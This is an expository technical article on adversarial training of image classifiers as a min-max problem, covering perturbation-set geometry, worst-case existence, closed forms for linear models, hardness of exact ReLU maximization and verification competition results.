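# Adversarial training as a min-max problem over a convex, compact perturbation set

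## Adversarial examples and the min-max training objective

Adversarial training prepares a machine-learning model to stay accurate when someone makes small changes to its inputs that are meant to cause errors. Ordinary training looks for weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that make the average error on a collection of examples small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average error small even when each example is changed, within fixed limits, in the way that makes the error largest. This is a min-max problem, a minimization over weights that contains a maximization over the allowed changes. Most work on adversarial training concerns neural networks that classify images.

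Much of the theory depends on the geometry of the set of changes the opponent is allowed to make. Theorems commonly assume that this set is convex (no dents or holes) and compact (of finite extent, with its edge included), and some include its diameter, the largest distance between two of its points, in the final formula. In *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds*, Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021) make these assumptions to work out how long adversarial training takes when it must also protect the privacy of the people in the data.

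### A panda that became a gibbon

GoogLeNet, a neural network that recognizes objects in photographs, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to the photograph, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. The pattern alone looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that the model misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly.

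Goodfellow and colleagues named their single-step method the fast gradient sign method. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the network's error. It then moves every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases the error. In this example the amount was 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record once GoogLeNet has rescaled it.

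Small changes to many input values can add up to a large change in a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of d input values by a weight and adds up the results. If m is the average absolute weight and every input value moves by r in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by r·m·d. For a small colour picture with d = 3,072 and r = 8/255 (eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale), that is about 96 times the average weight. If the directions are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical change is r·m·√d, less than twice the average weight. The large change therefore depends on the small ones all moving the sum the same way, and it grows with the number of input values. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to happen in them too. Their main evidence is that such a crude attack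 works on neural networks, which supports the explanation but doesn't quite prove it.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes of 0.25 per pixel gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, a type of neural network popular at the time, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, unlike the one in the panda picture, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it is acceptable because MNIST images are essentially black and white, so people can still read the digits easily.

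Classifiers were known to be vulnerable to manipulation before 2014. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) cites Dalvi and colleagues for the manipulation of classifiers as early as 2004, and Biggio and colleagues (2013) and Szegedy and colleagues (2014) for attacks that change the input only slightly.

### Building the objective

Start with ordinary training. There are n examples; the i-th consists of an input xᵢ, which is a list of d numbers, and a correct label yᵢ. Write w for the weights and f(w, x, y) for the loss, a number that is large when the model with weights w handles input x badly given that y is the right answer. Ordinary training minimizes the average

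(1/n) · [ f(w, x₁, y₁) + … + f(w, xₙ, yₙ) ].

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. It estimates the expected loss on new data, which nobody can compute because the probability distribution behind the data is unknown (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019, *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*).

The perturbation set S contains the changes v that the adversary may add to an input x, so the model receives x + v in place of x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe S in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as a formal statement of the adversary's power. For images, they want S to contain the changes that leave a picture looking the same. No theorem determines S, so whoever trains the model has to choose it.

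With S fixed, each example has a worst-case loss:

max over v in S of f(w, xᵢ + v, yᵢ).

The inner maximization is the search for the v that maximizes the loss. The label yᵢ stays fixed while the input changes, which assumes that no perturbation in S is large enough to change the correct label. If S allowed a perturbation that turned a 3 into a genuine 7, the objective would penalize the model for classifying the digit correctly.

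Finally, average the worst-case losses and minimize over the weights:

min over w of G(w), where G(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over v in S of f(w, xᵢ + v, yᵢ).

G(w) is the robust loss, also known as the adversarial loss. Since "no change" is a member of S in every case that matters here, G(w) is never smaller than the ordinary average loss, and enlarging S can only raise it. Mądry and colleagues state the same objective with an expected value over the whole data distribution in place of the average over n examples. (They also write ρ for the robust loss, where ρ is here the diameter of S.)

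A small value of G(w) limits the share of examples on which any allowed attack can succeed. Mądry and colleagues make the stronger claim that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack fools the network, but G is an average, so some examples can still have a high loss. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A misclassified example has a probability of at most one half on the correct label, so its loss is at least ln 2, or roughly 0.69. If G(w) is 0.07, the adversary can therefore cause errors on at most about a tenth of the n examples, whatever attack it uses within S. Applying this bound requires knowing G(w), which is hard to compute for a neural network because the inner maximization is hard. In practice people run projected gradient descent (PGD), a stepwise search that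 may stop short of the true maximum and so underestimate the loss.

For one simple model the inner maximization has an exact answer. Logistic regression with labels y = +1 and y = −1 has the loss log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs and b a constant. Let the adversary move each input value by at most r. The most it can do is lower y(w·x + b), the margin by which the model is right, by r times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The worst-case loss is therefore

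log(1 + exp(r‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

and the min-max problem has turned into an ordinary minimization. Goodfellow and colleagues work through this case (their printed formula multiplies the penalty by y as well, which is right only for y = +1). Their logistic model for telling 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error on clean digits to 99% on digits altered by up to 0.25 per pixel. The formula looks like L1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep the weights small. But the penalty here sits inside the logarithm, so once the model is right by a wide margin it fades away, whereas weight decay goes on charging the same price for ever.

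Averaging over S, by adding random noise to the training data, would take much less computation than maximizing over S, but it gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training maxout networks on MNIST with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel and then attacking them with the fast gradient sign method. The error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, about the same as the 89.4% of a network with no protection. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. Random noise rarely lines up with the harmful direction, so few of the noisy training inputs are difficult for the model. The 17.9% slightly overstates the strength of the defence, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. The training loss was also an equal mix of clean and altered examples, so it was not quite G(w). The results are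 still strong evidence that training on worst-case changes protects a network better than training on random ones.

### One adversary or n adversaries

G(w) as written above has n separate maximizations, one for each example. Theoretical work often describes the game differently. In the version of Lowy and Razaviyayn a single adversary picks a whole list v = (v₁, …, vₙ) at once, with one perturbation for each example. The set of all such lists is Sⁿ, the n-fold product of S with itself. For a loss that is an average, define

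H(w, v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(w, xᵢ + vᵢ, yᵢ), and G(w) = max over v in Sⁿ of H(w, v).

This G is the same function as before. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) present the two forms as equivalent in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, and the proof is short. Whatever list the joint adversary picks, the i-th term of the sum is at most that term's separate maximum, so the joint maximum cannot exceed the average of the separate maxima. Conversely, the list of each example's worst perturbation belongs to Sⁿ because every entry belongs to S, so the joint adversary can choose it and reach that average.

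The second half of the argument requires the adversary to choose each example's perturbation independently. Suppose instead that it must apply the same perturbation to every example. Take two examples with losses v and −v, where v is between −1 and 1. Choosing v separately for each example, 1 for the first and −1 for the second, gives an average loss of 1, while using a single v for both always gives (v − v)/2 = 0. A perturbation budget shared among the examples breaks the equality in a similar way. The equality also depends on how the individual losses are combined. Lowy and Razaviyayn allow losses that are not averages, such as the largest of the n individual losses. Separate maximization still works for the largest loss, because raising one example's loss never lowers the overall loss. It can fail for combinations where raising one example's loss does lower the overall loss.

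Training code uses the separate form. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, this means 50,000 searches, one per training image, with 3,072 unknowns each. A computer can run these in batches. The joint form would require a single search with about 154 million unknowns, which is impractical, but it treats training as a two-player game with one payoff function H(w, v), so theorems about such games apply directly.

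### From Wald to neural networks

Mądry and colleagues trace their min-max objective, which judges a choice by its worst outcome, back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The principle appears in the title of Wald (1945), *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, and Wald (1950), *Statistical Decision Functions*, made it part of a general theory. One of the book's examples is a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after inspecting only some of them. A decision rule's expected loss depends on the share of defective items, which the buyer does not know. A minimax solution is a rule whose largest expected loss, over all the possibilities, is as small as possible. Wald considered this a reasonable choice when there is no known probability distribution over the possibilities, and he interpreted the problem as a two-player zero-sum game. In adversarial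 training, the unknown quantity is the perturbation v, and the rule is the weight vector w.

Robust optimization applied the same thinking to engineering and planning problems. *Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, opens with PILOT4, a test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Many of its coefficients appear to be measurements or estimates, which are unlikely to be accurate beyond three or four digits. If they are off by just 0.1%, the supposedly optimal solution can violate one of the constraints by as much as 450% of the required value. Robust optimization addresses this by specifying an uncertainty set U of all the data one is willing to consider, then minimizing the worst-case objective value over U while satisfying the constraints for every member of U. For the test library that includes PILOT4, protecting against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective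 by less than 1%. Ben-Tal and colleagues hold the decision maker responsible for the consequences only when the true data lie in U. Adversarial training has a similar limit, since a low robust loss does not guarantee good performance under perturbations outside S.

In PILOT4, random errors were nearly as harmful as worst-case ones, with an average violation of 125%, whereas image classifiers are far less sensitive to random noise than to noise chosen to fool them. This is why the adversary is usually thought of as a malicious person in machine learning and as chance in robust optimization.

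Robust regression lies between the two fields. It fits a linear formula to data while allowing for errors in the inputs. In Gambella and colleagues' formulation, the learner minimizes over the coefficients and the adversary maximizes over errors in the entire table of inputs. Because the uncertainty set covers the whole table and need not split into one set per row, the maximization does not automatically split into n separate ones.

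Researchers described adversarial training of neural networks in worst-case terms almost from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in 2014 that their training procedure "can be seen as minimizing the worst case error" under an adversary's changes. *Parseval Networks* (2017) defines an adversarial example as the input with the largest loss within a given distance of the original, and credits Shaham and colleagues (2015) with a way of approximating it by treating the loss as linear. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues made the min-max objective central, specified S in advance, and tackled the inner maximization with many steps of PGD, where earlier work had mostly used one. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, and their best MNIST network more than 89%. Under weaker attacks, made without direct access to the network, accuracy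 was above 64% and 95% respectively. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and supported this with experiments, including 100,000 restarts of the search around individual images. Their accuracy figures were surpassed long ago, but their formulation has become standard.

### The shape and size of S

If an input has only two values, a perturbation is a point in the plane, and the origin represents no change. S is then a region around the origin.

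The region is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A filled disc and a filled square are both convex. A crescent is not, because the segment from one tip to the other crosses the gap, and neither is a ring, because a segment can cross its hole. If the set of allowed perturbations is convex and contains v and v′, it also contains every blend t·v + (1 − t)·v′ with t between 0 and 1.

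An image is a point in a finite-dimensional space, where a set is compact if it is closed and bounded. In the plane, a bounded set fits inside some large circle, and a closed set contains its own edge. A disc, for example, is closed only if it includes its rim.

The radius r of S is the length of its largest perturbation, and the diameter ρ is the greatest distance between any two of its points. If S is symmetric about the origin, meaning that it contains −v whenever it contains v, then ρ = 2r when both are measured in the same norm. The largest perturbation and its mirror image are 2r apart, and no two points of S can be further apart because each is within r of the origin.

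The usual perturbation sets are norm balls, which contain every v whose length in a chosen norm is at most r. According to Liang and colleagues, the popular norms are ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞, with ℓ∞ the most studied for attacks. All three balls are convex and compact, and each has diameter 2r in its own norm. Theorems, however, usually use the Euclidean (ℓ₂) diameter, and most of the confusion comes from this difference in how length is measured.

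| Ball of radius r | What it allows | Shape on paper | Euclidean diameter ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | absolute changes add up to at most r | square standing on a corner | 2r |
| ℓ₂ | Euclidean length of the change is at most r | disc | 2r |
| ℓ∞ | each value changes by at most r | square lying on a side | 2r√d |

The last entry follows from the Pythagorean theorem. Opposite corners of the ℓ∞ ball, (r, …, r) and (−r, …, −r), differ by 2r in each of d coordinates, so the distance between them is the square root of d·(2r)², or 2r√d. This diagonal is √d times the side length, which is about 1.4 times for a square and 100 times in 10,000 dimensions.

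A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a common choice for S is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Its Euclidean diameter is 2 × (8/255) × √3,072, or about 3.48. An ℓ₂ ball with the same diameter has a radius of about 1.74. Larger photographs used for classification are often 224 × 224 pixels, so d = 150,528. For these, an ℓ∞ ball with half the radius, 4/255, has a Euclidean diameter of about 12.2, which is three and a half times as large.

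This does not by itself make the second adversary stronger, because the space of all possible images has grown as well. The cube of valid pixel values has a Euclidean diameter of √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for the larger photographs. The ball's diameter has shrunk from 6.3% of the cube's diameter to 3.1%. A formula that contains ρ gives very different numbers for the two data sets, but much of the difference is due only to image size.

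The joint adversary's set, Sⁿ, is larger still. Two lists in Sⁿ are furthest apart when their entries are ρ apart for all n examples. Squared distances add up, so the diameter of Sⁿ is √(n·ρ²), or ρ√n. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, this is about 778. Lowy and Razaviyayn attribute an extra factor of √n in their running times to this scaling.

### Keeping pixels valid

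A norm ball takes no account of the fact that pixel values have limits. If a pixel is already completely black, the adversary cannot make it darker. Attack programs deal with this by clipping, which means that they reset any value outside the valid range to the nearest valid one, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes for the fast gradient sign method. In the formulation of Liang and colleagues the limit is part of the set. Expressed in terms of perturbations, the set for input x is

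S(x) = all v with length at most r for which every value of x + v lies between 0 and 1.

The perturbation set is the intersection of a norm ball with a shifted cube. Both are convex and compact, so their intersection is too, and theorems that require only these two properties still apply. The intersection is never empty because it always contains v = 0.

Clipping to the valid pixel range makes the set depend on the input. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius r = 8/255, a mid-grey value can move by 8/255 in either direction, but a value of 0 can only increase and a value of 1 can only decrease. The set becomes a box with side lengths between r and 2r, so it need not be symmetric about the origin, and the rule ρ = 2r no longer applies. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean diameter of S(x) ranges from 1.74, for an image whose values are all 0 or 1, to the full 3.48. MNIST images are close to the lower extreme because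 nearly all their pixels are black or white. With r = 0.25 and d = 784, the unclipped ball has diameter 14, and clipping reduces this to little more than 7.

The joint adversary now chooses from the product S(x₁) × … × S(xₙ) instead of Sⁿ. Because this set is still a product, the n maximizations separate, and its diameter is at most ρ√n, where ρ is the diameter of the unclipped ball. Leaving the ball unclipped is also an option, and it keeps S the same for every example. The adversary can then choose some perturbations that produce invalid images, so the robust loss is at least as large as the clipped one, and any upper bound on it also holds for valid images.

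## Why a worst perturbation exists and where in the set it lies

Writing "max over v in S" assumes that some allowed perturbation produces the largest loss, and for some sets none does. Suppose the input is a single number, the adversary may add any v strictly between −1 and 1, and the loss at v is simply v. Whatever v the adversary picks, a slightly larger allowed v gives a larger loss. The loss therefore has a supremum of 1 (the smallest number that no loss exceeds) but no maximum.

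If the perturbation set S is compact and not empty, and the loss is continuous in the perturbation v, then S contains a worst perturbation by the extreme value theorem. Its loss is at least as large as that of every other perturbation in S.

The proof starts with a sequence of perturbations in S whose losses converge to the supremum. Because S is bounded, a subsequence converges to some point, and because S is closed, that point belongs to S. The loss is continuous, so its value at that point is the limit of the losses along the subsequence, which is the supremum.

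### When a condition fails

The opening example has no worst perturbation because the interval lacks its endpoints. The same can happen in any number of dimensions when S is a ball without its surface. This is harmless in practice because adding the missing boundary points to a bounded set turns the supremum into a maximum without changing its value, as long as the loss is continuous on the enlarged set.

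An unbounded set is a more serious problem. If an adversary can change the inputs to a logistic regression model by any amount, it can make the loss arbitrarily large by pushing any input value with a nonzero weight far enough in the harmful direction. Minimizing the robust loss is then pointless, because it is infinite unless all the weights are zero and the output doesn't depend on the input.

With the usual kinds of neural network, cross-entropy loss is a continuous function of the perturbation. The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 for a correctly classified one, is not continuous because it jumps at the decision boundary. A single classifier still has a worst perturbation under this loss, because a function with only two possible values always attains its maximum. A classifier that picks one of infinitely many rules at random may not have one, since its expected loss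 can take infinitely many values.

For example, let the correct label be +1 and S = [−1, 1]. The classifier uses rule k with probability 1/2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and rule k gives the perturbation v a score of v(v − 1/k), which is negative only when 0 < v < 1/k. Suppose only negative scores count as errors. A small positive v then causes an error under every rule with k < 1/v, so the expected loss approaches 1 as v shrinks to 0. At v = 0, every score is zero and the loss is 0. So no perturbation is worst, even though S is convex and compact. If a score of zero also counts as an error, v = 0 causes an error under every rule and the maximum loss is 1.

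Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) use the second convention in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. It makes the 0-1 loss upper semicontinuous when the score is continuous in the input, which means roughly that the loss takes the upper value wherever it jumps. The proof above then still works, because the loss at the limit point can't be lower than the supremum. They prove that a worst attack exists for every bounded, upper semicontinuous loss. They also show that randomness doesn't help the adversary against a fixed classifier, even a randomized one, because moving each input to one well-chosen point raises the loss as much as moving it at random.

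Compactness guarantees that a worst perturbation exists, even when the set is not convex. The set {−1, 1} is not convex, yet every loss has a maximum on it because it has only two points. A ring that includes both its edges is also compact but not convex. The open interval in the first example is convex but not compact, and the loss there has no maximum. The guarantee extends to the joint adversary, because the product Sⁿ is compact whenever S is.

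### Convex losses and extreme points

The extreme value theorem gives no hint of where in S the worst perturbation lies. Finding it takes some knowledge of the loss, and the simplest useful property is convexity. A loss h is convex in v if its value at a blend of two perturbations is never more than the same blend of their losses:

h(t·v + (1 − t)·v′) ≤ t·h(v) + (1 − t)·h(v′) for every t between 0 and 1.

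A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, which is highest at its rim. It reaches its maximum over S at an extreme point of S, a point that doesn't lie strictly between two other points of S. The extreme points of a square are its four corners, and those of a disc are all the points on its edge.

The proof rests on a standard fact of geometry. In d dimensions, every point of a convex and compact set is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of its extreme points. Let v be any perturbation in S, and write it as such an average of v₁, …, vₖ with weights t₁, …, tₖ that add up to 1. Convexity gives

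h(v) ≤ t₁·h(v₁) + … + tₖ·h(vₖ) ≤ the largest of h(v₁), …, h(vₖ).

So the loss at one or more of these extreme points is at least as high as at v. Interior points can match the highest loss among the extreme points, as they do when the loss is constant, but they can't exceed it.

A similar argument shows that if the loss is convex in v, S and its convex hull give the same robust loss. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points of S, so its loss is at most the largest loss among those points. The hull also contains S, so its maximum loss can't be smaller. For example, an adversary restricted to the rim of a disc can cause the same maximum loss as one that can use the whole disc. The hull also has the same diameter as S, because the distance between two points is a convex function of each of them.

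How much this narrows the search depends on S. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the ℓ₁ ball has 2d = 6,144 extreme points, which a computer can try one by one. The ℓ∞ ball has 2ᵈ extreme points, a number with 925 digits. The ℓ₂ ball has infinitely many, because every point on its surface is extreme.

### Linear models

For a linear model, the worst perturbation can be found without a search. Let the model's prediction be w·x (adding a constant would not change the argument), and let the loss ℓ(w·x, y) be convex in the prediction. The perturbation v affects the loss only through w·v, so we only need to find how large the adversary can make it.

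The dual norm answers it by definition: ‖w‖_* is the largest value of w·v over all v of length at most 1. With a budget of r the largest value is r‖w‖_*, and by symmetry the smallest is −r‖w‖_*. As v ranges over the ball, the prediction therefore covers the interval from w·x − r‖w‖_* to w·x + r‖w‖_*. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so

max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of ℓ(w·(x + v), y) = max over s = ±1 of ℓ(w·x + s·r·‖w‖_*, y).

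A maximization over d unknowns has become a comparison of two numbers. The worst perturbation itself is just as explicit, and Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, write it out for the squared, logistic and hinge losses under any norm. For the three usual balls it looks like this:

| Adversary's norm | Dual norm of w | Perturbation that raises the prediction most |
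|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights | move every value by r in the direction of its weight's sign |
| ℓ₂ | ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length | move a distance r in the direction of w |
| ℓ₁ | ‖w‖∞, the largest absolute weight | spend the whole budget on the value with the largest absolute weight |

The adversary reverses the perturbation's sign to lower the prediction. In the ℓ∞ case, the perturbation is exactly the step taken by the fast gradient sign method, so this simple attack is optimal for linear models.

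For classification, the earlier formula for logistic regression with an ℓ∞ ball extends to other norms and losses. If the loss is h(y(w·x)) for a decreasing function h, the worst-case loss is h(y(w·x) − r‖w‖_*), whether or not h is convex. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) uses this form with an ℓ₂ ball whose radius may differ between examples.

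Salehi and Hassibi conclude that when a flat boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, an ℓ₂ adversary with the same small enough radius r for every example doesn't change the classifier that training approaches. Ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest example. If r is smaller than that distance, adversarial training approaches the same direction. The robust max-margin problem requires y(w·x) ≥ 1 + r‖w‖₂ for every example, and dividing w by 1 + r‖w‖₂ turns this into the ordinary requirement y(w·x) ≥ 1. The robust weight vector is therefore longer, but it has the same direction and makes the same decisions. Unequal radii can move the boundary, because examples with larger perturbations must then lie further from it.

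An ℓ∞ adversary acts like an ℓ₁ penalty because it can change the prediction by up to r|wᵢ| through the i-th weight, and these changes add up. Shrinking a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the total by as much as shrinking another from 1.02 to 1.01, so training tends to set weights that contribute little to the fit to zero. Against an ℓ₂ adversary, shrinking a small weight barely changes ‖w‖₂ when other weights are large, so small weights tend to stay nonzero. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) compare the ℓ∞ case to Lasso, a regression method with an ℓ₁ penalty that sets many weights to zero, and the ℓ₂ case to ridge regression, which only shrinks them.

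As with logistic regression, this penalty sits inside the loss, unlike Lasso's. For squared loss the worst case is

(|w·x − y| + r‖w‖₁)² = (w·x − y)² + 2r·|w·x − y|·‖w‖₁ + r²‖w‖₁².

The middle term multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the error, so it penalizes the weights more on examples that the model fits badly.

The closed form also makes large problems practical. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted the traits of 504 lines of wheat from their whole genomes. Their specialized solver finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day. ℓ∞ adversarial training with a default radius explained 35% of the variance, compared with 38% for Lasso with a penalty tuned by cross-validation. The ranges around these figures overlap heavily, so the default radius did about as well as tuning.

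### A regression with one weight

The smallest interesting case has one example and one weight. The input is x = 1, the correct answer is y = 1, and the model predicts w times its input. The adversary adds v from S = [−r, r], and the loss is (1 − w(1 + v))². The dual norm of a single weight is |w|, so the closed form gives

G(w) = (|1 − w| + r|w|)².

With r = 0.5, the adversary can turn the input into anything between 0.5 and 1.5:

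| w | Loss without an adversary | Worst v | G(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 3.0625 |
| 0 | 1 | any | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5625 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.5 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 or 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5625 |

The worst perturbation is always an endpoint of the interval, as it must be by the extreme-point argument, so replacing S with the two points {−0.5, 0.5} would leave the last column unchanged. At w = 1 both endpoints are equally bad, and G has a kink where its slope jumps from −0.5 to 1.5.

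For w between 0 and 1, the formula simplifies to G(w) = (1 − (1 − r)w)². If r < 1, G decreases until w = 1, so the best weight is 1, as it is without an adversary, but the loss there is r² instead of 0. If r > 1, G increases, so the best weight is 0. The adversary can then flip the sign of the input, so the model does best to ignore the input. If r = 1, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally good.

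### Neural networks

Neural networks lose the convexity that made these cases easy. Most are built from units that compute ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Three of them are enough to produce a tent:

g(v) = ReLU(v + 1) − 2·ReLU(v) + ReLU(v − 1).

This function is 0 for v ≤ −1, rises to 1 at v = 0, and is 0 again for v ≥ 1, so it is neither convex nor concave. If g is the loss and S = [−2, 2], the loss is 0 at both extreme points, and the worst perturbation is v = 0, in the middle. A set and its convex hull can now also have different robust losses. For example, the maximum loss is 0 over {−2, 2} but 1 over its hull, [−2, 2].

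The extreme-point argument still holds in part for a ReLU network. The network divides the input space into flat-sided regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input plus a constant. Cross-entropy is convex in those outputs, so the loss is convex in v within each region. If S also has flat sides, as the ℓ∞ ball does, some worst perturbation must be a corner of one of the pieces into which the regions cut S, but it need not be a corner of S itself, since those are only a few of the candidates.

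Checking every candidate point becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, found exact maxima for networks with 32 ReLUs and three inputs by checking all 8,436 points where three boundaries could meet. With 20 inputs, the same method would have to check about 3 × 10¹⁷ points.

A cleverer method can't avoid this difficulty in general, because exact maximization for ReLU networks is NP-hard. A method that always solved it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits the result to the 2017 paper that introduced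 Reluplex, an early exact solver. The ReLUs make the problem hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if every unit passed on its weighted sum unchanged, finding which outputs the network can produce would reduce to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently.

One construction in Soltanalian's paper starts with a graph, a set of points with links between some pairs of them. Each point i has an input value xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the network computes the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all links. This takes only two ReLUs per link, since |xᵢ − xⱼ| = ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ). The sum is convex, so some corner of the cube, where every value is 0 or 1, is a worst case. Each corner splits the points into two groups, and the sum counts the links between the groups. For a triangle, the best split cuts two of the three links. For a general graph, finding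 the split that cuts the most links is Max-Cut, which is NP-hard.

Here the set is a cube, which is convex and compact, and the loss is also convex. By the extreme-point argument, the loss attains its maximum at one of the cube's 2ᵈ corners, but this doesn't identify which one. Convexity of S makes it easy to minimize a convex loss or maximize a concave one, but not to maximize a convex loss, let alone one that is neither convex nor concave.

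Maurya and colleagues write the inner problem for a network with one hidden layer as a difference of two convex functions, and state that a standard algorithm for such problems reaches the global optimum. The Max-Cut construction casts doubt on this claim. Its network has one hidden layer and fits their formulation, so an algorithm that always reached the global optimum quickly would also solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Methods of this type normally guarantee only a stationary point.

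Results from 2026 show that finding the worst perturbation can remain hard even when the weights are randomly perturbed or the network is narrow. Soltanalian proves that even after every weight receives random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, no exact solver has an expected running time that is polynomial for every starting network, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on precisely aligned weights. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), the usual hardness proofs use one neuron for each true-or-false variable, so their networks get wider as the problem grows. But *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks only four neurons wide on convex input sets, and shows that approximating the worst-case output to within a certain fixed error is also NP-hard. These results concern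 the worst network an opponent could construct and don't show that trained networks are usually hard, which has to be tested by experiment.

### What exact solvers manage

Verifiers are programs that check whether any perturbation in S changes the network's answer, which is slightly easier than computing the size of the maximum. A complete verifier eventually settles the question. Most of the leading ones use branch and bound. They first replace each ReLU with simpler bounds, which gives an upper limit on how much damage any perturbation can do. If the limit is low enough to rule out a changed answer, the proof is finished. If not, the program splits the problem, for example by whether a certain ReLU is active or inactive, and bounds each part separately. The number of parts can grow exponentially. An incomplete verifier stops after the bounding step, so it is fast but often returns "unknown".

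An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. In 2025, its main track had eight teams and 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, it ranked 13 programs on 24 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound program that runs on graphics processors, won. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, finished close behind.

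The most informative figures come from outside the contest. To prepare one of the benchmarks, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The classifiers were produced by certified training, which aims for robustness that a verifier can prove. S was an ℓ∞ ball in every case.

| Data set and radius r | Network | Correct without an adversary | Proved correct for all of S | Undecided |
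|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 questions (about 5%) remained undecided. The true accuracy against the worst perturbation is at least the share proved robust and at most that share plus the undecided share. For the standard network at 8/255, this range is narrow, from 35.49% to 36.83%. At 2/255, the ranges overlap, with 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard network and 60.28% to 74.61% for the wide one, so these runs do not show which is more robust.

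In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63.3% of a sample of 60 of these questions. That figure looks worse than the table's because the sample deliberately included many hard cases, 18 of which the program had already failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. On two other image benchmarks, with a limit of 100 seconds per question, the best programs solved 80% for CIFAR-100 and 89% for TinyImageNet, again after the organizers had removed the easiest cases. A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard the questions are, since α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about a network with 138 million weights, although some of them allowed changes to only a single pixel.

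ACT's result on two small vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, needs caution. The program declared all 200 questions safe, while α,β-CROWN declared 123 safe. The benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack was easy to find, so a false "safe" would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one such answer for eight of the 13 programs, including one for α,β-CROWN.

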